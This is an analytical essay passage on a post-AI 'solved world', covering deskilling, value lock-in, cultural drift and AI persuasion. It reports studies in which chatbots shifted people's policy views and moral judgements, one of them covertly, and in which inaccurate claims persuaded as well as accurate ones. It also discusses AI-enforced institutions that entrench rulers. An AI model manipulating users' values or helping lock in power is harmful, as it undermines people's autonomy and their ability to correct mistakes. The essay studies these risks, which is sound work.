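Lee is an exception. He retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the number one, there was an entity that could not be defeated. His reaction makes sense for someone who had spent his life trying to be the best. Few other players lost anything comparable, because almost everyone who plays Go or chess has always known that somebody could beat them easily.

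Games are also the activity most likely to survive, since a machine can't win a player's game for her. A mathematician may love her work as much as a chess player loves chess, but she also wants to know whether a theorem is true, and once a machine has proved it, she has her answer. Proving it again herself would be much more like solving a chess problem. She might find that enough, but the popularity of chess is weak evidence of how many mathematicians would, and even weaker evidence about doctors or engineers, whose work other people need for its results.

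### Calhoun's mice

People who warn about abundance often cite a mouse colony known as Universe 25. The ethologist John Calhoun started it in 1968 at the US National Institute of Mental Health, putting four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.7 metres square. They had plenty of food, water and nesting material, and no predators. He described what followed in *Death Squared* (1973). The population grew to 2,200 in about a year and a half, and then births collapsed. Mothers abandoned or attacked their young. Some males fought constantly, and others, whom Calhoun called the "beautiful ones", withdrew and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived, and the colony eventually died out.

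Universe 25 is weak evidence that abundance destroys the will to live, because the mice lacked space. They were crowded into a pen they couldn't leave, whereas in the wild many of the young would have moved away to find their own territory. Calhoun himself blamed crowding. He thought older animals held every place in the colony's social order, which left young mice no role to grow into. Testing whether abundance was responsible would require giving mice the same supplies and enough room to spread out, or the same crowding and less food. Universe 25 was a single colony with no such comparison. Its members were also all descended from eight animals, so inbreeding may have contributed.

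Humans cope with crowding much better than Calhoun's mice did. When the psychologist Jonathan Freedman put people into crowded rooms in the 1970s, he found that density alone did them little harm. People can also agree on rules, build upwards, have fewer children and invent new things to be good at.

If the colony has any lesson for a solved world, it is that social position stays scarce even when food is plentiful, and people who lack a place in society might withdraw from it. Unemployed people provide better evidence for this because they can say how they feel, whereas the animals' feelings have to be inferred from behavior such as grooming.

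### Living among people who still work

None of these people live in a society where work has ended, and this affects how they experience their free time. Cristobal Young and Chaeyoung Lim (2014), in *Time as a Network Good*, looked at the moods of more than half a million Americans on different days of the week. Workers feel better at weekends, but unemployed people improve by almost as much, although they have no job to take a break from. Young and Lim argue that this is because free time is worth more when friends and family are free too.

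This suggests that studies of the unemployed overstate how lonely a world without work would be. If everyone were free during the week, an unemployed person's weekdays might feel much more like weekends. Retirees and lottery winners who cut their hours would benefit in the same way. On the other hand, people who live among workers can enjoy things that depend on others working. They have colleagues to visit, news from the office, and a daily rhythm in the streets even if they no longer follow it.

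The subjects also couldn't redesign their minds. A listless man in Marienthal had no way to make himself curious again, whereas someone with access to brain editing could. This difference matters little until brain editing arrives, but after that, evidence about how unedited people feel may be almost irrelevant.

Being needed is the hardest factor to allow for, because people in all these cases still have others who rely on them. A lottery winner may have children to feed, a pensioner may look after a grandchild, and a chess enthusiast may work as a nurse. Even in Marienthal, the women had families who depended on them, and they seem to have borne the closure better than the men. If people cope without paid work because they are needed at home, the retirement studies are too optimistic a guide to a world in which machines also look after children.

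## How a rich and safe society could stop improving

A society could stop improving even if its people coped well with a life of leisure. Stagnation here means a lasting halt in the improvement of knowledge, morals, institutions or individual lives. It could come from completion, when a society has discovered nearly everything there is to discover; from disuse, when people stop learning because they rely on machines for knowledge; or from lock-in, when some feature of civilisation, such as its values or rulers, becomes fixed for a very long time. How much people would lose depends heavily on the cause.

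### Running out of discoveries

A society at technological maturity would have no major inventions left to make. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects progress to slow well before that, as inventors explore more and more of what is possible.

If discovery stopped, the main losers would be researchers who want to be the first to know something. People who only use knowledge would lose little. Basic arithmetic has hardly changed for centuries, but it is still useful and still new to every child. Whether one person would eventually run out of novelty is a separate question.

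A plateau at a very high level isn't necessarily a catastrophe. In Bostrom's classification, it could still be a flawed realisation, but it wouldn't be permanent stagnation, because humanity would already have reached technological maturity.

Suppose a civilisation improves for 10,000 years and then stays at the same level for a billion. The period of improvement is about one hundred-thousandth of its history, so its total value depends almost entirely on the level it reaches. Someone who values progress for its own sake may feel that this misses something, but slower progress to the same level would mean that more generations lived with problems their descendants solved.

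The danger in completion is also mostly that a society could be wrong to think it had finished, and people might stop looking for improvements too early. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought that physicists had probably established most of the grand principles. Within 11 years, others had begun both quantum theory and relativity. Mistakes of this kind may be harder to notice in ethics than in physics, because a society with bad morals can run smoothly for centuries instead of failing visibly, as a bridge built on bad physics does.

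### Doctors who get used to AI

People can already stop using a skill because a machine has taken it over, and some of the best measurements of what happens next come from colonoscopy. A doctor uses a camera to search the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The clinics used it on some days but not others, so the researchers could compare unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived with those from the three months after.

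Before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years' experience on average. With the tool on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still lower than before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that earlier trials may have overstated the tools' benefit if the doctors working without AI had got worse through using it at other times.

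The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so something else may have changed. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work might explain the result. This is possible, but the number rose mainly because Poland suspended a screening programme, which freed the clinics to see other patients. The doctors may therefore have been seeing different people without being much busier. The number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so they may have missed mostly the less dangerous growths.

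*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way. A more recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods.

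The trial's results make it unlikely that experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp fell by more than about a quarter, whereas the best estimate from Poland was a fall of nearly a third in the odds of finding an adenoma. The trial is less informative about beginners, because some did very few colonoscopies in the last period, and improvement from ordinary practice over nearly two years could have hidden a loss of skill.

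Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able, which would also explain how people with decades of experience got worse in a few months. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments consistent with this explanation. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping. In the other, doctors reading mammograms did worse when they expected AI to help.

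How people use a machine probably matters as much as whether they use it. The Go professionals who improved after programs became stronger than they were study with the machine but have to play without it. A similar approach may work in medicine. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

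These studies cover one medical procedure over months or a few years, and all the doctors still needed the skill. They can't show what would happen to people who had never needed it. But losing an unused skill need not be a great loss in itself. Few people today can make a fire without matches, and most would be happy never to need to.

Stagnation becomes more serious when people lose the knowledge they need to judge what machines tell them. A patient who can't read a scan can ask another doctor. If no human could read one, people could only ask another AI, and they would have no independent way to tell whether both were wrong. This might be an acceptable risk for scans, because patients' health would eventually show whether the machines were right, but people might not notice if decisions about how to run a society were going wrong.

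People can usually relearn a skill lost through disuse while records and patient teachers exist, but they would first have to realise that they needed it. If nobody in a society could judge its institutions, people would struggle to see any reason to change them, even if they were free to do so.

### Making values last

Lock-in is much harder to reverse, because the means of reversing it may be locked in too. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case that lock-in is possible in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Such AI doesn't have to be superintelligent.

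By their definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in when uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run falls sharply. This covers human extinction, as well as rulers who could change their laws but never will. As they admit, the definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and is still open to argument.

Their argument begins with how values are preserved. Writing lets values outlive the people who held them, but it preserves too little detail. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing. A digital mind could answer such questions. For example, the founders of an institution could spend years explaining to an AI what they meant by "preserving democracy" and working through difficult cases with it. Later generations could then start up the original AI and ask it to rule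 on new cases.

The founders would also need someone to carry out those rulings. Human officials and soldiers have their own goals, and many governments have fallen because their supporters turned against them or failed to defend them. AI systems that shared the institution's goals would not have that reason to rebel, and if they also produced its energy and goods, human workers could not bring it down by going on strike.

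Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman then suppose that most of the world's powers agree to set up such an institution and give it the means to defend itself. It could keep copies of everything it needed in many places, so that no local disaster would destroy it. They think it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They argue that people could build it, but say much less about whether anyone would.

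### Why copies help so much

Copying works because independent errors rarely happen together. Suppose an institution stores its constitution on one computer, and the text has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted in each period. After 100 periods, the chance that it has changed is 63 per cent.

Now suppose it keeps seven copies on separate computers, compares them at the end of each period, and restores them all to the version most of them share. This can go wrong only if at least four copies fail in the same period. There are 35 ways to choose four copies out of seven, so the chance that exactly four fail is 35 × 0.01^4 × 0.99^3. Adding the much smaller chances of five, six or seven failures gives a total of about 3.4 in ten million.

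Seven copies would still have a 29 per cent chance of at least one bad vote over a million periods, but 21 copies would reduce that chance to about 1 in 30 billion. Tripling the number of copies thus makes the institution vastly safer with few extra resources, and there are more efficient methods than plain copying.

But the institution has to keep repairing the copies. Without repairs, each copy would be more likely than not to have failed after 69 periods, and so would a majority of them. The errors also have to be independent. If something such as a hidden flaw in their shared software had even a one-in-a-million chance per period of corrupting all seven copies at once, that risk would be about three times the risk of a bad vote from independent errors. Spreading the computers around the world would keep one earthquake from destroying them all, but it wouldn't protect them from a shared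 flaw.

### Values that change by learning

Error correction can't prevent an AI from changing its mind for reasons that seem good to it. An AI has to learn about the world to act competently, and its values may not be separate from the rest of what it knows. Human values seem to be tied to habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so new experience can change them. If AI is similar, seven perfect copies might all read the same book and adopt the same new values. A vote among the copies would then be unanimous, so it wouldn't restore the values the founders wanted to preserve.

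Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest several remedies. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier state, or start up the original to check what more experienced versions were doing. For an important decision, it could give several fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and see whether they agreed. It could also test an AI in thousands of simulated emergencies to find out whether it remained loyal.

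None of this settles what counts as drift. An original copy that has learned nothing since the founding may reject a conclusion because the conclusion is wrong, or because the copy doesn't yet understand the reasons for it. An institution that trusted its founders completely would side with the copy in both cases, and so would block moral progress as well as corruption.

A cautious institution could go further and forbid any philosophy or technology that might lead its AI systems to question their values. This is probably the most worrying part of the argument, because values could then last even if they would not survive serious thought. The institutions would have stopped people from exploring new ideas, so the society's knowledge would stagnate as well as its laws.

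The authors are confident in their claims about storage and defence but less sure that AI systems could stay aligned for so long. They know of no convincing reason why total stability would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about the stability of a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, because it could stay stable by never changing anything.

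Some lock-in would be worth having, such as a permanent ban on slavery, and some stability may be necessary to prevent anyone from locking in something terrible. One proposal is an institution that resists all changes except those made in ways people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. It would still have to decide who could vote and which changes of mind counted as reflection. The worst mistakes to lock in would be those that stopped people from recognising or correcting other mistakes.

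### Why history might settle down

One objection is that nothing has ever lasted that long. MacAskill replies that constant change so far doesn't mean change will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably but eventually comes to rest. He thinks several causes of past change could disappear within a fairly short time.

Death is one of the limits on how long the same people can hold power. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and none of them would have aged. Biological life extension could also keep the same people in power, and they would have more reason to hold on to it because they would expect to enjoy it for much longer.

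Children also tend to disagree with their parents, but people might one day choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they create. A dictator could have citizens designed to adore him, and then he wouldn't need to spy on them. Well-meaning parents could also do damage by ensuring that their children share the moral views of the day. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances when older scientists die and a new generation replaces them, and thinks that moral progress may partly depend on the same turnover.

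Adults might also make their own preferences permanent. A believer could make herself so certain of her religion that no evidence would change her mind. If she also made herself want to stay certain, she would not want to undo the change. MacAskill fears that people who are not fanatics might do this too, since they could face social pressure to prove their loyalty by making their convictions permanent.

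With aligned superintelligence, people could make their values last in several ways, including through AI-enforced institutions. Those values would also face fewer disruptions. New inventions have often disrupted the hold of those in power, but after technological maturity there would be no more inventions. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

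Rulers wouldn't need all these powers at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its position for 10 years and uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". So the decisive moment could come long before anyone had the technology to rule forever.

MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either wonderful or worthless, and both are equally likely. The variance would fall by a third if a well-informed observer in 2100 could be about 79 per cent sure which was coming. That would be a large change for one century, but much would still be undecided. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

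The figure is his own judgement, not the output of a model. It depends heavily on advanced AI arriving soon and speeding up everything else. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his argument, MacAskill gives a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. Someone who thinks this much less likely should expect a smaller reduction this century, though the same mechanisms could still matter later.

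### Whether competition would break it up

Robin Hanson made the main case against this view in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality doesn't make values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their founders indefinitely, but their values often change a great deal. Software never ages, yet people keep rewriting it, and it tends to stop working properly over time.

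Immortality also doesn't let anyone take over the world, since many immortal beings could compete with each other. Hanson thinks that permanent control would need a single power that kept its values stable and imposed them everywhere. He finds only one route to this in MacAskill's book, in which one AI suddenly becomes more capable than everyone else combined, and he considers it unlikely. He adds that even a power that ruled the whole Earth would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years.

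Hanson's examples are less convincing against AI-run institutions than against immortality alone. Nations change partly because new people with different ideas keep joining them, and an institution run by copies of one AI could avoid that. Software often fails because the systems around it change, which would happen less in a society that had stopped inventing things. Still, nobody has built a complex system that keeps learning for centuries without changing its goals, so he is right that the burden of proof lies with those who think it possible.

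The reply to his point about competition is that stability doesn't require a single ruler. MacAskill suggests that rival countries could sign treaties and give all their military AI systems the goal of upholding those treaties. Each side would need a way to check the other's systems, which may be possible if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Rivals could also coexist indefinitely if defence were much easier than attack, as it might be between distant stars.

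Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that competition may no longer favour some values over others. In the past, societies with certain values grew faster or fought better. But if an aligned AI can run a factory or an army equally well whatever its final goal, a society's values would affect its strength much less. This argument seems right about competence but less so about priorities, because a society that spends half its income on making people happy will have less to invest than one that cares only about growth. Unless the first society can defend itself with few resources, it may eventually have to copy its rival or lose.

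Much therefore depends on whether defence stays easier than attack. In the past it never stayed easier for long, because new weapons eventually overcame defences such as castles and trenches. At technological maturity there would be no more new weapons, but nobody knows whether the final ones would favour attackers or defenders. If they favoured attackers, the competition Hanson describes would continue until someone won, and the winner might then lock in whatever it liked. Aliens would be little help in either case, since a wait of a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

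Hanson accepts that competition might eventually make values converge, but he thinks central powers with authority to regulate competition would make them converge much faster. He is therefore wary of MacAskill's "long reflection", in which humanity would secure its safety and then spend perhaps centuries debating what to value before doing anything irreversible. Any authority strong enough to protect that debate could also end it. MacAskill recognises a version of this problem, which he calls the lock-in paradox, in which people may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

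A society that escaped lock-in could get worse as well as better. Leaving everything to competition is risky because the values that win may be no better than those that lose. A ruthless society may conquer a kind one, for example. People can also abandon good values when no rival forces them to, a possibility Hanson explores in his theory of cultural drift.

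## How people's values could drift in a world without need

Value drift is change in what people or AI systems value that they would not endorse on reflection. A society with no enemies or shortages could drift a long way before anything forced it to notice. But people can disagree about which changes count as drift. Someone from 1700 who visited a modern city would probably admire its hospitals but be appalled by how few people prayed, and might conclude that its people had lost their way. The locals would reply that they had made moral progress, for instance by abolishing slavery.

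### Telling drift from progress

The simplest test for value drift, which counts every departure from current values as a loss, rules out any improvement. Someone from 1700 could use it with equal justification to condemn the values people hold today. Keeping only ultimate values fixed, and letting the views that serve them change, is more reasonable, but most people couldn't say which of their values are ultimate. For example, a man who thinks he values hard work for its own sake may find, once machines do everything, that he only valued what it earned him.

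A better test is what people would endorse if they knew more and thought more carefully. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith discusses the closely related view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. This had been roughly his own best guess, but he sees three problems with it. The test is circular because people need values to choose which idealised self to trust, and someone who prizes calm argument will choose differently from someone who prizes prayer. It is indeterminate because the answer may depend on the order in which people learn and experience things. A woman who reads the case for animal rights and then spends a year on a farm may end up with different convictions than if she had done these in the opposite order. The test is also passive because it treats values as something to discover, when people partly have to decide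 who to be.

Carlsmith concludes that, without some strong assumptions about the facts, an idealised self can't be an authoritative standard. But if people would condemn a change, such as coming to enjoy cruelty, after almost any careful way of thinking about it, that is still a good reason to call it drift. This test works badly when careful people would end up disagreeing, which may be true of most changes over thousands of years.

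Waiting to see which values last would mostly show which ones spread well. A creed that led its followers to have more children would spread just as fast if it were false.

Another approach is to judge a change in values by how it came about. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose one man comes to love jazz by going to concerts out of curiosity, while another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first could have stopped or changed course whenever he liked.

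Looking at how people's values changed avoids having to judge the new values, but it can miss manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, doesn't count an AI as having distorted a user's values if the user reflects on what it says and feels that the new view authentically represents their values. That seems right for an honest conversation, but a skilful manipulator would also leave people feeling that the new view was their own.

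### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson argues that humanity's great advantage is cultural evolution, in which people copy each other's behaviour and groups with harmful customs die out or get absorbed by their neighbours. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pictures cultures as a cloud of points that must stay inside a moving region where cultures thrive. The cloud is more likely to keep up if it has many points, those outside the region quickly disappear, the region moves slowly, and the points don't wander much on their own.

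Hanson thinks all four conditions held in 1700. Most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand members. War, famine and disease regularly destroyed the weaker ones. The world's population took about a thousand years to double, and people mostly tried to live as their parents had. Since then, governments have merged the peasant cultures into one or two hundred nations, and Hanson believes the world's elites now share a single culture. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, activists become heroes by changing customs, and cultures hardly ever die.

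He thinks some progress continues, because businesses can still try new methods and copy what works. The problem is with norms that a whole society enforces, because nobody can test an alternative alone. An employee can't ignore her company's rules on paperwork, so only competition with other companies will show whether those rules are any good. If the whole world shares a norm, no competing society can show whether it is any good.

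In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson names falling birth rates as the most plausible symptom of drift. He also suspects that people are reverting to forager habits that natural selection had suppressed in farming societies. He expects the world's population and economy to peak and then decline, and innovation to halt. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, would take over within a few centuries, then grow rich and start drifting too.

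Hanson's cultural drift is different from value drift. His list of forager habits includes more leisure, more democracy, and less war. Many people would endorse these habits on reflection, even if the habits made their culture less likely to last.

### Objections to Hanson

The forum post *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose point of view cultural drift is a problem, since selection would be working as it should if the Amish replaced modern liberals. Hanson replied that people value things about their own culture that would disappear with it, just as Romans who liked Roman culture had reason to prevent its fall. That is a good reason for liberals to worry, but it shifts the argument from the health of cultural evolution to what people value now.

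In the essay *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, Hanson's interviewer finds Hanson's reasoning suspiciously circular. Hanson wants to save parts of modern culture from natural selection, but he blames the culture's troubles on people having escaped natural selection. The interviewer also doubts that a smaller population would stop innovating, and quotes Robert Boyd, an expert on cultural evolution, who thinks that scientific institutions have made progress less dependent on population size. Hanson answers that innovation would stop according to standard economic models, but Charles Jones, who built one of the main models, says his results are not a forecast.

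The projection about the Amish is also fragile. They number roughly 400,000, so matching today's world population would take about 14 doublings, or nearly 300 years. Throughout that time, they would have to maintain their birth rate, and most of their children would have to stay Amish. Hanson himself accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep the economy growing while the population fell.

People can also correct mistakes without selection. Farmers used to learn which crops failed by going hungry, but scientists can now test seeds without anyone starving. Testing works well when people agree on what counts as failure, but much less well for values, because people dispute what it would mean for a value to fail.

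### Whether abundance would make it worse

The table follows Hanson for 1700 and today, and then extends his conditions to a solved world.

| What keeps cultures adapted | 1700 | Today | A solved world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate cultures | Hundreds of thousands | One dominant elite culture | More if isolation is cheap, fewer if everyone uses the same AI advisers |
| Failing cultures disappear | Often | Rarely | Almost never |
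| Conditions change slowly | Yes | No | Not at first, but yes after technological maturity |
| People keep to old ways | Mostly | Less | Unclear, since long lives may slow change and brain editing may speed it up |

Abundance would remove most of the remaining selection among cultures, so by Hanson's reasoning cultural drift should get worse. But the drift would also do less of the damage he fears. If machines provide the food and nobody ages, almost any culture could last indefinitely, even one with wasteful customs and few children.

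That leaves very little to restrain value drift. In 1700, a custom that made people miserable might also have weakened their village. In a world without need, it would hurt only the people who lived under it. Losing that protection matters, though selection between societies never protected people very well, since slavery and conquest flourished for thousands of years while such selection was strong.

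Hanson's remedies would be hard to accept. He says reviving poverty, war and disease might help, though the harm would obviously be severe. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful that capitalism could drive the evolution of AI cultures strongly enough to end the drift. But he warns that people might prevent this by requiring AI to be aligned with human culture, so successful alignment could rule out the solution he is most hopeful about. One reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to exclude humans altogether.

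### Small losses over many generations

Values could change almost completely without any generation noticing much, because parents and children would still agree about almost everything. Suppose each generation keeps 99 per cent of its predecessor's values, and the losses accumulate independently. After *n* generations the share left is 0.99^*n*, so after 500 only about 0.7 per cent remains. At 25 years to a generation, that takes 12,500 years, a short time for a civilisation that might last millions.

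The model leaves out several things that could change the answer, including the revival of lost values. If each generation also revived 1 per cent of the values that earlier ones had lost, the surviving share would settle at one half. Revival is plausible for values rooted in human nature, such as love of one's children, because they don't depend entirely on teaching. In a plastic world, though, people could change human nature too.

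It also treats all values as equally fragile. Suppose a tenth of them are so secure that each generation loses only 0.01 per cent of that tenth and about 1.1 per cent of the rest. The average loss in the first generation is still 1 per cent, but after 500 generations nearly 10 per cent of the values remain, almost all of them from the secure tenth. If the secure values are the important ones, such as not wanting people to suffer, their survival might be enough.

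Real losses of values may not be independent either. A society that stops believing in God may give up many related customs within a few decades. But values can support each other. People who still care about honesty, for example, have a reason to restore fair trials.

Most importantly, the model measures only the loss of values and doesn't account for what replaces them. Some of the lost values might be prejudices, and their replacements might be better. The model would give the same result, with under 1 per cent of the original values left after 500 generations, even if the changes were moral progress.

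### Edits that each seem reasonable

In a plastic world, someone who edited her own mind once a week would get through 500 steps in less than ten years, rather than 500 generations.

Suppose other people's suffering keeps a charity worker awake. She turns down her distress a little so that she can sleep and do her job properly, which seems sensible. Now slightly less troubled, she notices that guilt still spoils her holidays, so she turns that down too. Then her job starts to bother her because it takes up evenings she would rather spend at concerts, so she weakens her attachment to it. Fifty edits later, she is cheerful and wouldn't cross the road to help a stranger. She approved of every edit when she made it, but before the first one she would have been horrified by the result.

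Someone's values can drift when she edits herself, because each edit changes how she judges the next one. She may approve of every small change and still become someone her original self would not have approved of. Nobody has manipulated her, and she could have stopped at any point, so checking only the process would reveal nothing wrong with any step.

A person who worries that her values will drift could try to bind herself in advance. In a well-known thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him very slightly more willing to commit murder. He could do a lot of good with the money and would hardly change, but after one pill he would be slightly less reluctant to take another. He might therefore sign a contract that forbids him to take more than five. But by the fifth pill, he may see the contract as reflecting a prejudice he no longer holds.

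She could also ask a stored copy of her earlier self to approve each edit. This would block improvement as well as drift, as in an institution that always defers to its founders. For example, an eight-year-old who finds kissing disgusting would veto falling in love. She would probably do better to treat her earlier self's horror as a reason to stop and think, and let her later self explain what she has learned.

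People's values already drift through small choices, such as when an idealistic lawyer takes a series of jobs, each slightly less idealistic than the last. But her old friends may object, and her temperament changes slowly. Brain editing would let her remove both checks, because she could change her temperament quickly and remove her wish to listen to her friends.

### Advice and persuasion by AI

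People's values may also change because someone else wants them to. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, because an AI's users may want it to change other people's minds.

The best evidence that AI is good at persuading people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released in June 2026). It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

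AI shifted people's opinions by about 13 points, more than any human group tested. Ordinary people recruited online shifted them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points after choosing the topics and preparing for about eight hours. After two four-hour sessions studying how the AI argued, the debaters were still about 4 points behind it.

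AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. When limited to the debaters' speed and message length, it did no better than they did. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to get participants to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

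Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants about the same policies again, usually about ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

This is strong evidence that AI can win written arguments about policy, but we can learn little from it about deep values. A participant might support a policy because she now believes it would save money, while still caring about the same things as before. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also a small sacrifice. But people may talk to the same AI every day for decades, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of many conversations would add up.

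Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to testing morality itself. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. The high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the manipulation.

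The study was small, and only 26 people gave ratings low enough for the chatbot to raise. Chance could also explain some of the changes, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The researchers say further analysis ruled this out. Even so, someone can change her view of particular acts without changing her values, and the effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers were weak and inconsistent.

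AI could also change values without trying to persuade anyone. If billions of people ask the same few models how to live, any slant in those models will reach all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access. A shared slant would also, in Hanson's terms, reduce the variety of cultures.

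An AI adviser that carefully avoided influencing its users might still hold them back. If it suggested only hobbies that fitted a man's existing tastes, he might never try one he would have come to love.

### Communities that refuse to change

Some people would welcome an AI that kept their values from changing. Suppose AI is aligned, nobody has seized power, everyone has a comfortable income, and governments let families decide what their AI systems will show them. A pastor asks an AI how his congregation can keep its faith. The AI recommends lessons that prepare children to resist doubts, filters for what they read, and software that watches for signs of trouble. Those who follow its advice keep their faith. In the year 3000, their descendants might still be homeschooled and taught that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old.

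Insular communities today find it hard to shield their children from outside ideas. Parents have to vet books and friends, they often settle for inferior substitutes, and children who grow up without ordinary qualifications may struggle to find work. AI could write thousands of gripping novels that never challenged the faith, and provide an excellent mathematics tutor that never mentioned evolution. If nobody had to work, the missing qualifications would not matter. Life extension could also keep the same elders in charge.

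The parents would also have better reasons to be afraid. Today, only the very rich are worth a skilled manipulator's undivided attention, but cheap AI could study anyone as thoroughly as a human could in years. Parents who had read the research on AI persuasion could reasonably want some protection, even though most of the effects it found on policy opinions faded within months.

The congregation might stay closed, because many believers would rather keep their faith than adopt whatever a better-informed version of themselves would believe. If one AI told them their faith was mistaken, they could switch to another that disagreed. An optimist would still expect the congregation to open up eventually, because people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. But people can refuse to reflect, which is a practical problem for the reflection test too.

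Any estimate of how often this would happen is a guess. Some members would leave, and a government might insist that children hear other views. An adult who knowingly chooses such a life has a strong claim to be left alone, but a child who has never encountered an alternative has not made that choice.

### Why protection against drift can cause lock-in

A congregation that screens out every argument against its beliefs is well protected from drift, but the screening also prevents it from correcting its mistakes. It is hard to guard against both drift and uncorrected mistakes because whoever does the screening has to decide whether to let an influence through before anyone knows whether it would corrupt people or teach them something.

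Suppose a woman would meet 100 influences in one year strong enough to change her values, 90 of them manipulative and 10 of them good arguments. An AI filter that judges each kind correctly 90 per cent of the time would let through nine of each, so half the influences that reached her would still be manipulative. She could tighten the filter until it stopped 99 per cent of the manipulation. If that also blocked half the good arguments, about one manipulative influence and five good arguments would get through. She would be much safer, but she would lose almost half the moral growth the looser filter allowed.

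A more accurate filter would ease the conflict, but somebody would have to decide what counts as manipulation, and the pastor might include a geology textbook.

Two precautions would help with both dangers, and neither requires anyone to know in advance which values are right. People could make their edits temporary, which would also help with boredom, and communities could review their rules at set times with outsiders present.

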